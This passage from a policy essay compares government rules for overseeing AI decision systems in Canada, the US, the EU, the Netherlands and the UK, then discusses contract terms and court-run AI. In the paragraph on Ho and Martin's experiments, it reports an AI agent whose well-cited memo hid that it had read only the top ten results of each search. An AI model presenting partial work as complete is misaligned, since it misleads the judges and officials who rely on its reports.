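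Step 3 is harder for a private product. If the supplier won't reveal its training data, Green would trust the software less. He would then rule it out for decisions that need a lot of discretion, and elsewhere allow it only where rigorous research showed a benefit. Read literally, this would keep most commercial language models away from any decision that calls for judgement, which seems too strict. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested on default judgments made law students more accurate, even though OpenAI keeps the underlying model's training data secret. A clear result from testing people and software together is probably better evidence than access to the code.

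### What governments already require

Several governments have rules that resemble parts of this. Canadian departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how federal agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. The Netherlands and the UK publish registers of the algorithms their governments use.

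| Rule | Who checks before use | Who can stop the system | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department, with outside experts for systems above the lowest level of impact | The department's head, or a committee of ministers for the highest level | Few published assessments by 2024 |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | The public body that will use the system | The public body; a regulator can step in later | None, because the duty starts in December 2027 |
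| M-25-21 | The agency, including a reviewer who did not develop the system | The agency, which must stop a high-impact use that breaks the rules | Mixed at the April 2026 deadline |
| M-25-22 | A team of the agency's own specialists | The agency, by refusing or ending the contract | Little, though four agencies collected no lessons from their purchases |
| Dutch and UK registers | Nobody, since a register only records | Nobody | Most systems missing in the Netherlands in 2024; few UK entries in early 2025 |

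#### Canada

Canadian departments first assess an automated decision system with a questionnaire that has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 text of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. One outside expert reviews systems at levels II and III, and two review those at level IV. The department's top official approves level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves those at level IV. Amendments in June 2025 were meant to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials.

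The requirement for Treasury Board approval is the closest of these rules to Green's second stage, because elected politicians outside the department can refuse. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and its answers determine whether that approval is needed. The outside expert may also be a company that the department pays, although the department has to publish the review or a summary.

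The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments, about five years after the directive began. Canada's new register of government AI lists 409 systems, but it includes unfinished projects and office tools that the directive doesn't cover, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how many assessments are missing. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests linking each entry to any available assessment, which would help outsiders find the missing ones.

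*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in the register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it. The entries name suppliers and describe what the software can do, but rarely explain how staff learn to use it or recognise its failures. Many don't mention that the software could be wrong. The border agency's entry for a program that flags high-risk travellers and goods lists 28 collections of personal data. A traveller can learn from the entry that the program exists, but not whether it flagged her or how to object. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

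The government describes this register as an early version. It compiled the register from existing material, including answers to parliamentary questions (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). When it published the register in November 2025, it promised to consult the public in 2026 and then update an improved version regularly (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

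#### The United States

M-25-21 closes a gap that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves open. It treats a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't escape the rules merely by adding an official who signs. Before using such a system, the agency must test it, assess its impact, have an independent colleague review the assessment, and get the signature of someone who accepts the risk. The agency must also train staff and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

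The agency's chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI in the agency, can waive any of these duties if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. OMB states that the memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant cannot rely on it in court. The memorandum covers only the executive branch, so it does not apply to federal judges, state courts or counties.

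Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). They had until April 3, 2026 to bring these uses into compliance or stop them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system, and the State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two.

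Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which freed those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Both decisions may well be right, since office software is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But agencies make these decisions about their own systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 110 systems that agencies declared not high-impact even though they belong to a category presumed to be high-impact.

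The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop published its article. Homeland Security uses an app that identifies people from photographs its agents take, and the health department runs Medicare. The public therefore lacked up-to-date information about some of the systems with the most serious effects.

#### Europe

Under Article 27, a public body must describe how it will use a high-risk system, whom the system could harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must send this description to a regulator but does not need the regulator's permission. It does not have to provide evidence that the human oversight works, though Green considers that evidence the most important. None of the Canadian or American rules explicitly requires a trial of staff and software together either.

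Registers depend on agencies to report their own systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the national register. The UK made publication compulsory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

An auditor with legal powers can learn much more than a reader of a register, who cannot examine the systems directly. The Dutch auditors examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all the basic requirements, but they could not order the government to switch off the other six.

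### Contract terms that return control to the buyer

A public body can rarely inspect or test a supplier's system unless the contract allows it. M-25-22 sets out the terms American agencies should ask for in contracts tendered or renewed since the end of September 2025. Some are compulsory and others only recommended.

The agency must have the right to test the system regularly, and the supplier must give it enough access and time to do so. The agency must use its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see. If a supplier knew which 300 witness files a court used for testing, for example, it could adjust its product to do well only on those files. The contract also must not stop an agency from telling its own staff how the supplier tests the product or what the tests found.

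Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, a supplier whose proprietary software a department uses for decisions must hand over every released version. The government also keeps the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it for an investigation or court case. A term like that would have let Houston's school district check its teachers' scores. But a company that runs a language model on its own servers is unlikely to hand over the model, so a court that wants this protection may have to choose a model whose weights anyone can download.

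In M-25-22, OMB only asks agencies to consider requiring notice before suppliers add new AI features. It also encourages them to make suppliers meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. These are probably the most valuable terms for a language model, because a court's tests of one version are weak evidence about the version that replaces it. A court should also ask for enough notice to repeat its tests.

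Logs should record the prompt, the model and version, the output, and what the judge or official changed. Without them, nobody can rerun a request to find out why a summary left out an alibi, and an agency can't measure how often its staff override the AI. The public body should keep the logs itself. A supplier that stores every prompt would learn much about how judges think, and a judge's drafts are normally confidential.

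Data export and help with the move to a new supplier determine whether a public body can realistically leave its current one. In the earlier example, a court paid £1 million a year, a rival charged £800,000 and switching cost £2 million. Suppose the contract requires the current supplier to return the court's records in a standard format and train its successor, and this cuts the switching cost to £500,000. Over five years the court would then pay £4.5 million if it left and £5 million if it stayed. The court would benefit even if it never left, because the most the supplier could charge before leaving became cheaper would fall from £1.2 million a year to £900,000.

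M-25-22 requires protection against lock-in but leaves the details to each agency. Agencies could save effort by sharing wording that has worked. OMB asked for an online collection of such material, which the General Services Administration (GSA) was building. GAO found that officials at four agencies, including GSA, were not prepared to contribute because their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases.

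### AI that courts run themselves

Some courts want more control than a contract can give. How much they gain depends on which parts of the system they take over:

- **Chips and hosting** determine who can switch the system off.
- **The model** determines what it can do and which tendencies it has.
- **Court data** includes case files and judges' prompts, which somebody has to store and protect.
- **The interface** determines what judges see, which instructions the model receives and what the logs record.

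*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes that the American federal judiciary control the interface and protect its data, but rent everything else. Judges would use a secure test environment to put the same question to several leading models, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the results with ordinary research. At first they would use only public records. The aim is to learn what the models can do before courts use them widely in real cases.

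Many judges are already experimenting with AI on their own. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work. About 20% prohibited AI in their chambers, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

Ho and Martin's own experiments suggest what judges might learn. When they asked a model a question containing an invented court holding, it accepted the holding and reasoned from it. In another test, an AI agent took 18 minutes to search 88,800 public comments on a federal body's repeal of its environmental regulations and write a well-cited memo. Its log showed that it had read only the top ten results of each search. A judge who saw only the memo could easily have thought the search was complete.

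Contracts would have to protect the judges as well as the data. AI companies are parties to lawsuits, and one could improve its case by reading the judge's prompts. Ho and Martin want suppliers to keep no prompts, train no models on them and announce important changes. They also want to limit suppliers' ability to give judges a special version of a product. They cite Uber, which identified police and regulators and showed them a fake app with cars that never arrived.

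State courts already have a simpler test environment, described in *AI sandbox* by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports American courts. South Korea's Supreme Court is going much further by developing its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million.

| Layer | Proposed federal test environment | NCSC's sandbox | South Korea's sentencing model |
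|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hosting | Cloud companies | Microsoft | The court |
| Model | Several AI companies | OpenAI, since the tool is based on ChatGPT | The court |
| Court data | The courts, if suppliers keep to the contract | NCSC, in Microsoft's cloud | The court |
| Interface | The courts | NCSC | The court |

Even the South Korean court depends on chipmakers, but a chipmaker cannot easily change a model that is already running. The court can keep one version for as long as it likes, so its tests stay valid. However, the system may perform less well. Ho and Martin point out that a court running its own system has to use smaller, open models, though they think the gap with the leading models may be closing.

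At the other extreme, a company can supply a complete product for judges. Learned Hand, which checks lawyers' claims and drafts memos and orders, is working with the Los Angeles Superior Court on tools for every stage of a case. The Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use its technology, according to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026). The company designs the interface, so it has more influence over what a judge sees first than any supplier would have in the federal test environment.

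German courts have mixed public control with private software. IBM helped the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart build OLGA, which sorts thousands of similar lawsuits over diesel emissions by features such as engine type. IBM also worked with Frankfurt's local court on Frauke, which picks out the details of flight-delay claims and suggests standard passages from the judges' own earlier rulings. The courts supply the data and the legal wording but depend on IBM's expertise for the software. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have also been developing a language model for the justice system with two universities, which would give them more control over the model.

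Brazil's courts develop much of their AI themselves. The Supreme Federal Court worked with the University of Brasília on Victor, which sorts appeals by legal theme. The National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts, runs a platform called Sinapses where courts register and share their models, so a small court can use a tool that another court has already tested. The council's 2025 rules classify court uses of AI by risk and allow commercial language models under certain conditions. Courts that use these models still rely on the companies that supply them, but the council sets the terms. The disadvantage is that the judiciary builds, uses and checks the same systems.

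### Can institutional review become another rubber stamp?

Razmetaeva expects oversight by institutions to give the same false security as oversight by individuals. American cases partly support her, since agencies can relabel a system or leave its review unfinished and still use the system. Robodebt does too, since the Australian government launched it despite its own lawyers' early doubts. A public vote might not help much, because few people read technical reports, and those who depend on benefits may be the least able to attend a council meeting.

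But institutional oversight leaves more evidence of its failures. A claimant can't tell whether an official spent ten seconds or ten minutes on her file, but FedScoop could identify NASA's missing review because NASA had to publish its progress. Reviews also sometimes end in refusal or withdrawal, as they did at Veterans Affairs. If a government's reviewers approved every system for years, Razmetaeva's suspicion would be reasonable. Her argument is much weaker where an agency must publish the results and outsiders can overrule it than where the agency reviews itself in private.

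#### Too few experts

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists staff shortages and procurement problems among the obstacles to AI in US federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists expects smaller agencies, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes, to have more trouble building their own safeguards than well-funded ones. A county with one computer technician, for example, would need outside help to carry out Green's six steps.

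A county does not have to do all of this work itself if a state or a group of courts does most of it once for everyone. Stanford runs a test environment like the one Ho and Martin propose for nearly 40,000 students and staff, with one or two full-time engineers, one part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. At $40,000, that would be about a dollar per person each month. A judiciary would pay more for security, but running such an environment is far cheaper than developing a model. The county would still have to test the tool with its own caseworkers, because another county's staff may use it differently.

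#### Public systems can also be secret or unlawful

Public ownership does not guarantee openness. Spain, for example, refused to release the code of its BOSCO program. American federal judges work under interim guidance on AI that the judiciary has not published. Similarly, defendants may have no way to examine the internal court data behind South Korea's sentencing model. A model that learned from past sentences might also repeat any disparities in them.

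A publicly run system needs the same justification, testing and public review as one from a company. A court that builds its own tool may need outside review even more, since it has no supplier to question and may be reluctant to find fault with its own work. But the court can let an auditor examine its system without a company's permission, and no supplier can withdraw it.

#### The cost of waiting

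Review takes time, and delay can harm people too. In Pakistan, people wait years for rulings, and the AI assistant may have helped judges resolve more cases. A long review would have delayed any benefit.

The housing office's figures allow a rough estimate of when a review is worth the delay. If the office decides 20,000 claims a year, software that raises accuracy from 88% to 92% prevents 800 wrong decisions a year, so delaying it six months for a review results in 400 more wrong decisions. If the software instead lowered accuracy by four percentage points and stayed in use for three years, about as long as Robodebt relied on averaging, it would add 2,400 wrong decisions. A review that reliably catches bad software is therefore worth the delay whenever the chance of a bad system is more than one in seven. The record of Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas care algorithm suggests that an agency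 should not assume its chance is lower than that.

An agency can limit the downsides of testing by starting small. It could use the software for a random half of a few hundred claims while caseworkers decide the rest as before, much as Dane County did with its bail scores. Some claimants would benefit immediately, and the agency would get the evidence that Green asks for. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited size and length from its minimum practices, though agencies must still apply them where practicable. Such an exemption needs a firm end date, or an agency could avoid the full requirements for years by still calling its system a pilot.
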